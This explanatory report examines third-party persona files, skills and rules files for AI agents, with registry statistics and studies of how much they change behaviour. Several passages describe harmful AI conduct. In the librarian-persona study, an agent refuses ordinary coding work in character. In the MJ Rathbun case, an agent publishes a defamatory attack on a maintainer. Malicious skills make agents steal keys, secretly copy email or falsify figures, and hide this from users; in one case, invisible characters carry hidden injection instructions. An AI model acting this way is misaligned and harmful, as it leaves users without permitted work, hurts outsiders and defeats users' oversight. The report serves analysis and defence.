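# Third-Party Value Specifications for AI Agents: Risks and Governance

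## What third-party value specifications are and how they reach an agent

A value specification is a text, or a set of structured rules, that sets out what an AI agent should aim for, prefer, permit or refuse. An AI agent is a large language model plus a program that lets the model read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send messages, often for many steps without a person approving each one. A specification is third-party when its author is neither the company that trained the model nor the person who runs the agent. Typically, someone writes a file and puts it on a public site, and a stranger adds it to an agent that already has access to the stranger's email. The person who puts the file up is its publisher, the person who adds it to an agent is the installer, and the site is a registry if people can search it and install from it.

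The practice is new. Registries now hold more skills than any other kind of specification, but Anthropic added skills to its coding agent Claude Code only in October 2025, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills. A few months later OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, went viral, and its public registry, ClawHub, grew rapidly along with it. Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured the result in *After the Party*. OpenClaw reached version 2.0 in September 2026 (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026). People run it on their own machines and talk to it through WhatsApp, Discord or Telegram, and it keeps working between conversations. Almost everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is in a folder of plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a Northeastern University group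 that runs several of these agents, describes one of the files, SOUL.md, as "the closest thing to a constitution".

### The main kinds

Most specifications take one of five forms. Invented examples, mostly from a garden shop, show how they differ.

- A system prompt is text that comes before a conversation and sets the model's role and rules. *You are the assistant of a garden shop. Answer questions about plants and orders. Pass complaints to a member of staff.*
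- A persona file states an agent's character, principles and boundaries, and the agent program loads it at the start of each session. Its usual name is SOUL.md, where ".md" stands for Markdown, plain text with light formatting. *You are blunt and patient. You would rather lose a sale than recommend a plant that will die in the customer's soil. Never flatter.*
- A rules file gives standing instructions for a project or workspace. The name varies with the tool: Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf read .cursorrules and .windsurfrules, according to ClawSouls' *What is Soul Spec?*; OpenClaw reads AGENTS.md. *Run the tests before every commit. Ask before adding a new dependency.*
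- A skill is an installable package around a SKILL.md file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. *To restock: check the stock list, get three quotes, and choose peat-free compost unless it costs over 10% more.*
- A written moderation policy goes to a model that sorts posts, or another model's outputs, into allowed and disallowed. Some moderation models take the policy as ordinary text alongside the item they judge, so anyone who edits the text changes the verdicts. *Remove posts that offer invasive plants for sale. Leave up posts that ask how to get rid of them.*

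Some of these are hard to tell apart. OpenClaw copies persona and rules files into its system prompt, so the model receives them as parts of one document. Skills are easier to distinguish because the agent loads them on demand. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as a general instruction that is always present, and a skill as a procedure for one type of task that is stored outside the model and loaded only when that task comes up. The full system prompt takes up context in every turn, while a skill takes up only a line or two until the agent opens it.

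### What an agent can do and what it should want

ClawSouls, a registry for persona files, says that skills "define what an agent can do" and that persona files, which it calls souls, define who the agent is while doing it. This describes the purpose of each well, but it is a poor guide to what they actually contain.

The restocking skill above already breaks it. Getting three quotes is a procedure. Paying up to 10% more to avoid peat is a preference about the environment and somebody else's money, and it comes in the same sentence. The formal definition that Badhe and colleagues give makes it easy to see how this happens. They write a skill as

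*s* = (*A*, *I*, *C*, *T*, *π*, *E*)

where *A* is the condition that activates the skill, *I* the instructions, *C* the constraints on where it applies, *T* the tools it uses, *π* the flow of control and *E* the intended effects. None of the six is a place for preferences. *E* comes nearest, but it records the state the skill should bring about (an order exists) and not which of two acceptable orders is better. So preferences end up in *I*, mixed in with the steps, and nobody has to declare them. The same survey proposes a permission rule, under which a skill may activate only if its tools *T* are a subset of the tools the current context permits. That is a sensible limit on capability. It does nothing about the compost, because the agent needs exactly the same tools to buy either kind.

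Persona files, conversely, tend to specify capabilities as well. ClawSouls maintains Soul Spec, an open format that packages a persona as several files: SOUL.md for personality and behaviour, others for name, style, workflow rules and periodic tasks, and soul.json for metadata. The sample package in version 0.5 of the format is a "Senior DevOps Engineer", an expert in running servers. It lists the tools the persona expects, including a web browser and the ability to execute commands, and names a second package, a skill, as required. The tool list is informational, and agent programs need not enforce it. The format also has a field for ranked "safety laws", so a single package can specify both what the agent needs to run and what it must never do. Each law has a priority number and is marked "hard" or "soft". The default laws are adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and publishers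 may replace them with their own.

Some skills are designed to write an agent's values. One on ClawHub only creates or revises the agent's SOUL.md. Another, *Neokarma Soul.md Builder*, offers 128 personality traits in four modules, including one headed "Boundaries". Someone installing them who thinks of skills as tools and personas as character would classify both as tools. OpenClaw has also begun to package skills and personas together. Its *Claws* document describes an experimental format for a complete agent, in which one file lists the skills, outside services and scheduled jobs the agent needs, and the prose below the list becomes the new agent's SOUL.md.

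### One installation, from publisher to action

Suppose the restocking instructions are a skill with the name plant-order, and the owner of a garden shop wants it for her OpenClaw agent.

The publisher starts with a folder containing SKILL.md, a file that opens with a short block of metadata giving a name and description, followed by the instructions. One command uploads the folder to ClawHub with a version number. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page describes the registry as open by default. Anyone can upload if their account on GitHub, the main public host for source code, is above a minimum age, and automated checks run on each submission. ClawSouls has a slower process for personas. When it launched its registry, it explained that the publisher proposes the files as a change to a public GitHub repository, an automatic scan grades them from A+ to F, and submissions graded C+ or higher become eligible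 for inclusion.

The owner or her agent then searches ClawHub. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a search for "nursery supplies" can find plant-order even though they share no words. She types one more command, and OpenClaw copies the files into her workspace and records where they came from so that a later update command can fetch newer versions. She doesn't have to open SKILL.md at any point in this process.

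How a file reaches the model depends on its type. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* page, the program builds a new system prompt for every run. On most setups it pastes SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and a handful of other workspace files into the prompt, so the model receives them without having to open them. If the owner had installed a persona, it would now be part of every conversation. For skills, OpenClaw inserts only a list of each skill's name, description, location and a fingerprint of its contents, plus an instruction to open the relevant SKILL.md when a task matches. When the owner writes that compost is running low, the model compares her message with the descriptions, picks plant-order and reads the file. The full text is then in its context, the text it works from. The publisher wrote both the skill's instructions and the description the model uses to decide whether to read them.

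The agent then checks the stock list, collects three quotes, finds that the peat-free compost costs 8% more than the cheapest option, and orders the peat-free. The owner sees a sensible-looking order. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what skills actually do. They had malicious code in mind, but the compost order is a small example of the same gap without any malice.

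Several implementation details determine whether a value written in a file reaches the model. By default, OpenClaw cuts each workspace file at 20,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000, so part of a long specification may be lost. When the main agent hands work to a sub-agent, a helper with its own session, OpenClaw passes on AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md but not SOUL.md. The sub-agent therefore doesn't receive a boundary that exists only in the persona file, even though it may be the one placing the order. Similarly, current agent programs do not put Soul Spec's soul.json into the model's context, so a package can list four safety laws in its metadata, where a registry displays them, without giving the model any corresponding instruction. To address this, ClawSouls has since March 2026 required packages for robots and other physical devices to repeat the laws as concrete rules in SOUL.md.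 It only encourages this for ordinary text agents.

Even text that reaches the model only influences its behaviour. OpenClaw calls the safety guardrails in its system prompt "advisory, not enforcement", and refers operators who want hard limits to controls outside the model, such as tool permissions, approval steps and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can touch). An installed persona's promise never to spend over £500 is also only advisory, unlike a spending cap enforced by the bank.

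### One stream of text, and prompt injection

The reason lies in how language models work. At each step a model computes a probability for the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the tokens so far:

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

The sequence *x*₁ to *x*ₜ contains OpenClaw's own instructions, the persona, the skill, the owner's message and the web page of a compost supplier. Agent programs mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a web page. But the marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency that training produces, with exceptions. A well-built database program receives its command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it never executes the name, even if the customer typed a command there. A language model has only one channel, so whether it treats a sentence as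 an instruction or as information depends on what it has learned about similar sentences in similar places.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that gets a model to follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. For example, the supplier's page could contain a line in white letters that directs AI assistants to order the premium range, and the agent could obey it. Liu and colleagues define prompt injection by its effect, as instructions that manipulate an agent into bypassing safety controls or taking unintended actions.

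Installed specifications fit both definitions awkwardly. A hostile web page has to get the model to mistake data for instructions, but an installed file arrives as instructions, with the installer's approval. If plant-order contains a buried line about forwarding the shop's invoices to a stranger, most people would say the owner never authorised that, even though she installed the file. The 10% rule for peat-free compost is harder to call an injection, because it is in plain view and harms nobody's computer. Yet it leads the agent to spend her money according to someone else's priorities. A defence that looks for unauthorised commands may catch the invoice line, but it will miss the compost rule.

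### The markets as they stand

Skills make up most of the public supply. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, and 63% of the skills visible in June dated from March and April. Net growth then slowed from roughly 2,400 listings a week to about 900, bringing the count to 68,096 on 14 July.

Some collections are larger than ClawHub. skills.rest and skillsmp.com index skills from public GitHub repositories for use with several coding agents, and the web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, a directory with an install command and a leaderboard. *Agent Skills* (2026) collected 40,285 records from skills.sh on 5 February 2026. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* showed an all-time figure of 1,522,971 on 23 September, and its most popular entry, a skill for finding other skills, had 3.5 million installs. There are also paid shops. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack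 from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Claw Mart, which sells skills and personas as downloads and reports that creators have earned more than $100,000.

| Registry | Mainly holds | Listings and date | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Skills | 33,399 (March 2026); 65,175 (22 June); 68,096 (14 July) | Xiong and Zhang |
| skills.rest | Skills | 27,365 (December 2025) | Liu and colleagues |
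| skills.rest | Skills | 25,187 (January 2026) | *Do Not Mention This to the User* |
| skillsmp.com | Skills | 15,082 (December 2025) | Liu and colleagues |
| skillsmp.com | Skills | 73,193 (January 2026) | *Do Not Mention This to the User* |
| skills.sh | Skills | 40,285 (5 February 2026) | *Agent Skills* |
| skills.sh | Skills | 90,368 (31 March 2026) | Public dashboard cited by Wang and colleagues |
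| skills.sh | Skills | 1,522,971, all time (23 September 2026) | Vercel |
| Claw Mart | Paid skills and personas | Over 2,000 (April 2026) | Shop's own figure, cited by Wang and colleagues |
| ClawSouls | Persona files | Over 80 (May 2026) | ClawSouls |

These numbers are reliable only to an order of magnitude. skillsmp.com apparently grew almost fivefold in a month while skills.rest shrank, which looks more like a difference between two crawls than a surge in new skills. The collections that index GitHub overlap, so adding them up counts many skills twice. They also include many dead or trivial entries. Liu and colleagues started with 42,447 skills and had 31,132 left after removing duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and links to deleted repositories.

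Persona files are the specifications most openly about values, but their market is tiny compared with the one for skills. ClawHub's operators set up a sister site for them, onlycrabs.ai, with the same system of versions and tags. OpenClaw's *Soul format* page defines a soul on that site as a single SOUL.md with no extra files allowed, which is much narrower than a Soul Spec package. In May 2026 OpenClaw's *ClawHub* overview still listed souls among the things the registry hosts, but by 25 November it no longer did. ClawSouls counted its "curated" personas in dozens, while ClawHub counted skills in tens of thousands. If use differs about as much as these numbers do, most third-party values reach agents inside files that people installed for other reasons.

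Three older or looser channels have no comparable count. Programmers share rules files mostly as ordinary files in public repositories, and anyone who copies a project may get its rules file along with the code. OpenAI's custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a user configures with written instructions and can offer to others through a store. The instructions stay on OpenAI's servers, and the people who use the GPT do not normally see them. Platforms and communities share moderation policies with one another as documents, without a dominant registry.

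Hidden text is likely to become more common as publishers start making money from skills. A publisher who sells access to an agent, but not the skill file behind it, has a commercial reason to keep that file secret from the people whose requests it governs. Wang and colleagues found that outsiders could often extract such skills by asking the agent the right questions. Extraction hurts the publisher, but it is not an adequate substitute for disclosure.

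### Why people install them

The most obvious reason to use someone else's persona file is to save effort. A good one takes thought and several rounds of trial, and souls.directory, another collection of SOUL.md templates, invites visitors to pick a personality "instead of starting from scratch". Soul Spec saves further work by letting a user carry one persona from OpenClaw to Cursor to Claude Code without rewriting it for each program's file names and conventions.

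Expertise is probably the better reason. A skill written by someone who has run servers for fifteen years contains checks and cautions that a newcomer would not know to ask for, and Wang and colleagues attribute the market value of skills to this kind of packaged professional knowledge. The need for expertise also limits how much installers can learn by inspecting a skill, even when the file is short and open, because someone who needs an expert's procedure is badly placed to judge which steps are good practice and which reflect the preferences of the expert or the expert's sponsor.

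Shared specifications also let people adapt an assistant without asking the company that made it, since one default cannot suit every trade, language and community. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) grouped the skills on ClawHub by topic and found that English ones centre on technical infrastructure, such as programming interfaces, automation and memory, while Chinese ones lean towards applications in media generation, social content and finance. These are differences in what people want done, and are only weak evidence that communities want agents with different values. Some publishers are nevertheless clearly writing for such demand. For example, Brad, a popular persona at ClawSouls, is a formal development partner who works in Korean and English and puts results ahead of conversation.

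## How much an installed specification changes an agent's behaviour

A persona file can greatly change how an agent writes. Any effect on what the agent will and won't do is harder to establish, partly because most experiments measure style and because the same file can transform one model and barely change another.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post and comment while people mostly watch. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on it for a week. The control agent kept OpenClaw's default files. Four had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had a different AGENTS.md, in which the researchers varied how freely the agent could act and whether it kept a memory between sessions. A timer woke each agent about every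 twenty minutes, for roughly 400 sessions each. All thirteen had the same routine of answering replies, reading the 25 newest posts, commenting on three, upvoting, and writing a new post "if inspired".

The four personas were Oracle, which speaks rarely and doesn't explain itself; Explainer, which explains every idea in full; Contrarian, which looks for the view nobody has voiced; and Mirror, which adopts the tone of whoever it is talking to. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as did the control and the rules-file agents.

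| What varied | Mean words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Persona file (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules file (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

The Oracle persona averaged 9 words and the Explainer persona 261, a 28-fold difference. Averages across models ranged from 92 words to 216 (Claude Opus 4.7), a little over twofold, if the control counts as a fifth model. The frequency of disagreement phrases varied about tenfold across personas and about twofold across models.

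The 28-fold figure is easy to overinterpret because the persona files specified most of what the researchers then measured. Oracle's file contains the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and forbids questions, and Oracle asked none all week. Explainer's file calls for headers, numbered steps and plenty of examples, and Contrarian's describes disagreement as a gift. The gap between Oracle and Explainer therefore largely measures how well Gemini 2.5 Flash follows instructions about length. Wilson and colleagues more or less accept this when they explain the wide spread by saying that a persona file "directly encodes desired output style".

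The wake-up message also favoured the persona files, because every twenty minutes it reminded the persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". An ordinary installed persona sits in the system prompt without such reminders. The four agents with different models received a plain instruction to engage with the platform. The control received the persona version, so any difference between it and those four agents could come from the model, the prompt or both.

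The study also had only one agent per condition. Each agent carries its memory and earlier conversations forward, so its four hundred sessions are not independent trials, and nobody knows how far two identical Oracles would have drifted apart. This hardly matters for a gap between 9 words and 261, but it matters a great deal for the smaller differences. The disagreement measure is also crude, because it counts every "but" and "however" along with phrases such as "I disagree" and "the problem with". Contrarian's score of 33 per 100 sentences therefore does not mean that it disputed a third of what it read.

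The rules-file agents did not always follow the instructions in their files. Ghost, which had low autonomy and no memory, was instructed to prefer short responses and not to join new communities without careful consideration. It wrote slightly longer comments than the control and took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study. Sentinel had the same instructions plus a memory, and took part in four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits about where to post. This is plausible, but with one agent of each kind, the difference could also be chance. A request for brevity that was the theme of an entire persona cut another agent's comments to 9 words, while the request in Ghost's file, which was one bullet point among many, had no visible effect.

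The study did not measure anything about values, although several of the files contained boundaries that would have been worth checking. Contrarian was never to attack anyone personally and was to admit when an argument changed its mind. Oracle's persona file specified one post or comment per long session, but the shared routine required three comments every time. Which instruction Oracle followed would be more informative about installed values than the word counts are.

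### The same persona on two models

All four Moltbook personas ran on one model, so the study cannot show whether a persona has the same effect on other models. A coding experiment suggests that it often doesn't. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts, one neutral and three containing biographies of several paragraphs each. The biographies describe Maya, an engineer who likes structure; Ron, a minimalist from small startups; and Linnea, a research librarian. The researchers ran each combination five times, producing 480 answers.

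The researchers included Linnea only as a control for the length of the prompt. Her biography contains nothing about programming and no instruction to decline anything. With it, GPT-5.5 still wrote the code, and its average share of tests passed barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95. On Opus, 55 of the 60 answers contained a disclaimer in character, to the effect that she was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve contained no code, including one that began "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." Opus's average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67, mostly because these twelve refusals each scored zero. Without them the average would be about 0.84.

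Ron's biography worked more like an ordinary instruction. It mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and both models wrote less under it, Opus by 30% and GPT-5.5 by 25%. So GPT-5.5 does respond to persona text. It responded to an explicit cue about length but not to an implied one about who the speaker was, while Opus responded to both.

The exact numbers call for caution. Salomon and colleagues defined the counts of disclaimers and refusals after seeing the answers, so these observations still need a proper test. The study covers only one non-technical persona, two models and twelve tasks. When the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for the small number of tasks, the difference between the models in how much personas affected correctness was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116), though the difference in visible length remained significant. Still, the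 difference between 55 out of 60 and none out of 59 (one GPT-5.5 answer came back empty because it hit a length limit) is large enough to be clear without sophisticated statistics.

A reviewer could read Linnea's biography line by line and find nothing to object to, because the harmful behaviour appears nowhere in it. Testing helps only if the test uses the installer's model, and many installers change models often. Salomon and colleagues suggest that someone could deliberately write a persona to make an agent hedge and underperform without failing outright. They did not demonstrate such an attack, and their librarian persona had its effect by accident.

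The study could not show whether a good persona improves code, because both models passed nearly all the tests without one. The results are therefore not evidence against installing an expert persona.

### MJ Rathbun

In both experiments, the worst outcome was an unhelpful answer. But in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent with a fairly ordinary persona file published a personal attack on a volunteer.

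Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he recounts that the project had been receiving so many poor contributions from coding agents that it required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code. An account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on an issue that the project had labelled as a good first one for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was for human contributors.

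The agent responded by looking through Shambaugh's past contributions and publishing a post about him on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to it from the closed request. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is a work log with a section headed "Counterattack". It lists the commands the agent used to research "the target" and the steps it took to publish. It also describes the agent's grievance that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but closed the agent's request, which offered 36%. It includes "Research is weaponizable" in its list of lessons. The agent later posted an apology.

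The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. A later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, subtitled *The Operator Came Forward*, reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md. The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, rotated between models from several providers, and was instructed to find bugs, fix them, propose the fixes and blog about the work. The operator supervised it day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said their only response to the criticism that followed was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes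 an apology to Shambaugh that begins with "if", and notes that nobody has explained why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

The persona file begins by describing the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". It later includes the instructions "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", some encouragement to swear, and a single rule: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contains no jailbreak (an elaborate trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone, so a scanner looking for malicious content would have had little to flag.

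The omissions from Rathbun's file may matter as much as its contents. The default SOUL.md that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, from an OpenClaw version of April 2026, has lines about being careful with emails, tweets and anything public, asking before acting externally when in doubt, and not being the user's voice. Rathbun's file has none of these. If the default was similar two months earlier, someone or something removed the lines that applied to publishing a blog post about a stranger. A reader who checks a persona file for alarming sentences will not notice such omissions unless she compares the file with the original.

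The persona in the file probably made the attack more likely, but nobody knows by how much. Nobody has run the same agent with the default file for comparison. The post only partly fits the file. It ran to about 1,100 words, although the file makes brevity mandatory, and it plainly broke the one rule the file calls real. The agent had also been told to blog frequently and to answer criticism without checking back, so it already had the means and standing permission to publish the post.

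It is also unclear who wrote the file and who decided on the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction. He did not split that figure between the operator having written a combative persona and the agent having made it combative by editing its own file, which OpenClaw's default persona permits. Misspellings such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like a model's writing. In a passage quoted by commenters on Hacker News, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and guessed that they came from contact with Moltbook. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote a few lines and the agent added others later.

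The target of the attack estimated a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence for autonomy is the pace of the work: the code request, the attack and the apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity, with long posts appearing faster than a person could have researched and written them. However, the operator is anonymous, released no logs, and could have made up the persona file. Willison thought the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that prompting one to do it is trivial. These odds are the target's own judgement, though he presents the case against his view fairly.

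This case is relevant to third-party specifications because the persona's text would have passed as one, although as far as anyone knows the operator did not download it from a registry. Blunt, confident assistants that swear are popular, and a publisher could have accurately listed this file as a no-nonsense coding partner.

### Politics, groups and products

An installer can see when a specification makes an agent rude, but would find it harder to notice one that biased the agent's political answers, its treatment of some group of people or its choice of supplier. Experiments with prompted chatbots suggest that all three kinds of bias are feasible.

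Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* that some personas in ChatGPT's system prompt raised the toxicity of its output as much as sixfold. Whichever persona was in place, ChatGPT produced about three times as much toxic text about certain targets, including some races, as about others. These differences between targets came from the model rather than the persona, so a publisher could write a persona that mentions no group and still produce an agent that treats some groups worse.

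In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave a chatbot hidden instructions to answer as a partisan of the American left or right, then had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy questions with it. After a short conversation, people tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. Their 179 participants struggled to spot the advertisements and preferred answers with hidden ones to answers without. The plant-order skill's rule about peat-free compost would be a milder influence than either of these, and presumably harder to detect.

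All three studies used models that are now old and instructions that researchers wrote to get a strong effect. They show that prompt text can produce a slant and that people often miss it, but they don't show how many specifications on a registry are slanted.

The clearest evidence of how far a few lines of instructions can change a live product's behaviour comes from xAI, which publicly explained two failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

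In July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and that it said was separate from the underlying language model. It singled out a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

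The May edit was an order to take a position, so its effect is unsurprising. The July lines are more relevant to persona files, because any of them could appear in one. Mirror, from the Moltbook study, had a very similar instruction to use people's own words back at them, and nothing in the published results suggests that it became hateful. The difference may lie in the model, the rest of the prompt or the accounts Mirror interacted with. xAI's account also calls for some caution, because a company that sells a model has an interest in blaming the prompt. xAI also controlled the whole product, whereas a stranger's file has to compete with the developer's training of the model.

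### Whose instructions prevail

Developers try to settle that competition in advance by publishing documents that describe how their models should behave and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents give the most authority to the company that trained the model.

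In the Model Spec, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Many of OpenAI's own policies are only defaults, which developers or users may change. In OpenAI's example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse. A smaller set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, stays in force whatever a developer or user writes, so the model should refuse a request for help with making a bomb. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

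Anthropic's constitution lists three kinds of "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users. The constitution, too, has hard constraints that no operator or user can switch off, such as never providing meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

Neither scheme includes the publisher of a persona file or skill among its parties. In practice, a stranger's text gets the authority of wherever the agent program puts it. Persona and rules files go in the system prompt, which normally belongs to the developer or operator. Hermes, an agent program from the company Nous Research, goes further than most. According to Nous Research, the persona file SOUL.md comes first in the system prompt and replaces the built-in identity. The program inserts the file's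 text word for word after scanning it for security problems and cutting it to length. Hermes does not load SOUL.md from the user's current project folder, so copying a stranger's code does not give the agent a new persona.

Skills reach the model less directly, because it opens SKILL.md with a tool. Under both companies' documents, text that arrives through tools or in documents is information by default, with no authority of its own. The garden-shop owner's agent still has reason to follow plant-order, because OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model to open the matching skill and the owner installed it so that the agent would follow it. By installing it, she gave the file some of her authority but didn't specify how much. A ranking of authorities cannot settle whether that authority covers the preference for peat-free compost, because the answer depends on what she would have wanted.

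The new Model Spec addresses that kind of question in a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions. Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An installed skill with a mild bias is a difficult case.

The limits that no installed text may lift are therefore real but narrow. A line such as "Everything else is fair game" should not release a model from a hard rule about weapons, but these documents describe what developers train for, not what a model is guaranteed to do. They also cover only their own companies' models. The OpenClaw agents on people's computers run on a mixture of commercial and open models, and Rathbun's operator was switching between several.

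Most of the behaviour in this section comes nowhere near breaking a hard rule. Operators may legitimately change an agent's defaults on swearing, curt answers, strong opinions and how often it disagrees. An attack on a named stranger is different, because it harms somebody outside the conversation. OpenAI's previous Spec, OpenAI (2025), acknowledged that a model can do harm simply by following instructions, and told it to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. But on the operator's account, nobody instructed Rathbun to attack Shambaugh. The persona gave the agent a temperament, and the agent planned the attack itself, so the model had no single harmful instruction to refuse.

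Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does, but it does not let them turn Claude against the users it is serving. That protects a customer from the company whose chatbot she is using, but it leaves another gap, for commercial bias, when the operator is also the user. The garden-shop owner runs her own agent, so a sponsored preference in plant-order reaches the model as though she had chosen it herself.

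## Hidden and malicious instructions in shared files

Some publishers write files to cause harm, whereas the librarian persona was not written to sabotage an agent and Rathbun's operator denied wanting an attack on anyone. Since the start of 2026, researchers have found hundreds of skills on public registries that steal passwords, copy the user's email to a stranger or make the agent keep quiet about what it is doing. Estimates of their prevalence range from about one skill in 600 to one in four, mainly because the studies counted different things.

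### What harmful files do

Most confirmed malicious skills steal something. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study named after the kind of instruction it found, describes two malicious skills that also offered useful functions. One, math-calculator, included a calculator, but also code that gave its publisher remote control of the user's machine. The other, Flow Nexus, offered workflow automation, but it also searched the folders where developers keep their keys and sent what it found to a server labelled as analytics.

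Other files make the agent pursue the publisher's aims with the user's tools. AI Truthfulness Enforcer, from the same study, is presented as a safety tool but contains five instructions that override the agent's existing rules. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, describes a stranger case in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). A skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics made the agent report zero malaria in Nigeria, whatever the data showed. The skill stole nothing, and it is hard to see who would profit from the false figure. It may have been somebody's test, but a similar instruction could just as easily change a pollution reading or a competitor's product rating.

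Concealment usually accompanies theft or redirection. An email skill added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages and told the agent not to ask permission or mention it. Another skill, Slack Bridge, banned the agent from using the tool for asking the user questions. Because an agent regularly talks to its user, the publisher has to tell it to keep the secret, which ordinary malware doesn't require. These instructions are useful but inconclusive evidence of bad intent. VirusTotal chose not to count them because words such as "silently" also appear in legitimate skills, and simple rules could not separate the two.

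Finally, some files are openly harmful, and the installer wants what they offer. They harm somebody else, so warning the installer achieves little. Intent is also hard to judge from the file, because a skill for breaking into computer systems is a normal tool for a company testing its own defences. Liu and colleagues flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in their sample and advised readers to treat that as a reason for manual review, not as a count of malware. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark built from real third-party skills, addresses this by selecting skills that would cross a high-risk boundary if used without authorisation. It then gives the agent an ordinary task for which the skill would be useful.

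The largest count of openly harmful specifications covers custom GPTs. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Shen and colleagues studied 755,297 custom GPTs in OpenAI's store and identified 2,051 (about 0.27%) with policy violations, including privacy leaks and harmful content. This figure combines GPTs that harm their users with GPTs that provide harmful content users request, so it does not show how common either type is.

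### Text that a reviewer cannot see

The standard advice to read a file before installing it works only if the reader sees the same text as the model. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) showed how an attacker can hide instructions from the reader. His company, Pillar Security, prepared a rules file that looked harmless but contained further instructions in invisible characters. When a developer asked Cursor for a simple web page, Cursor added a script loaded from an outside site. It didn't mention the script, because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The hidden text also described the script as a security requirement, to get around the model's training.

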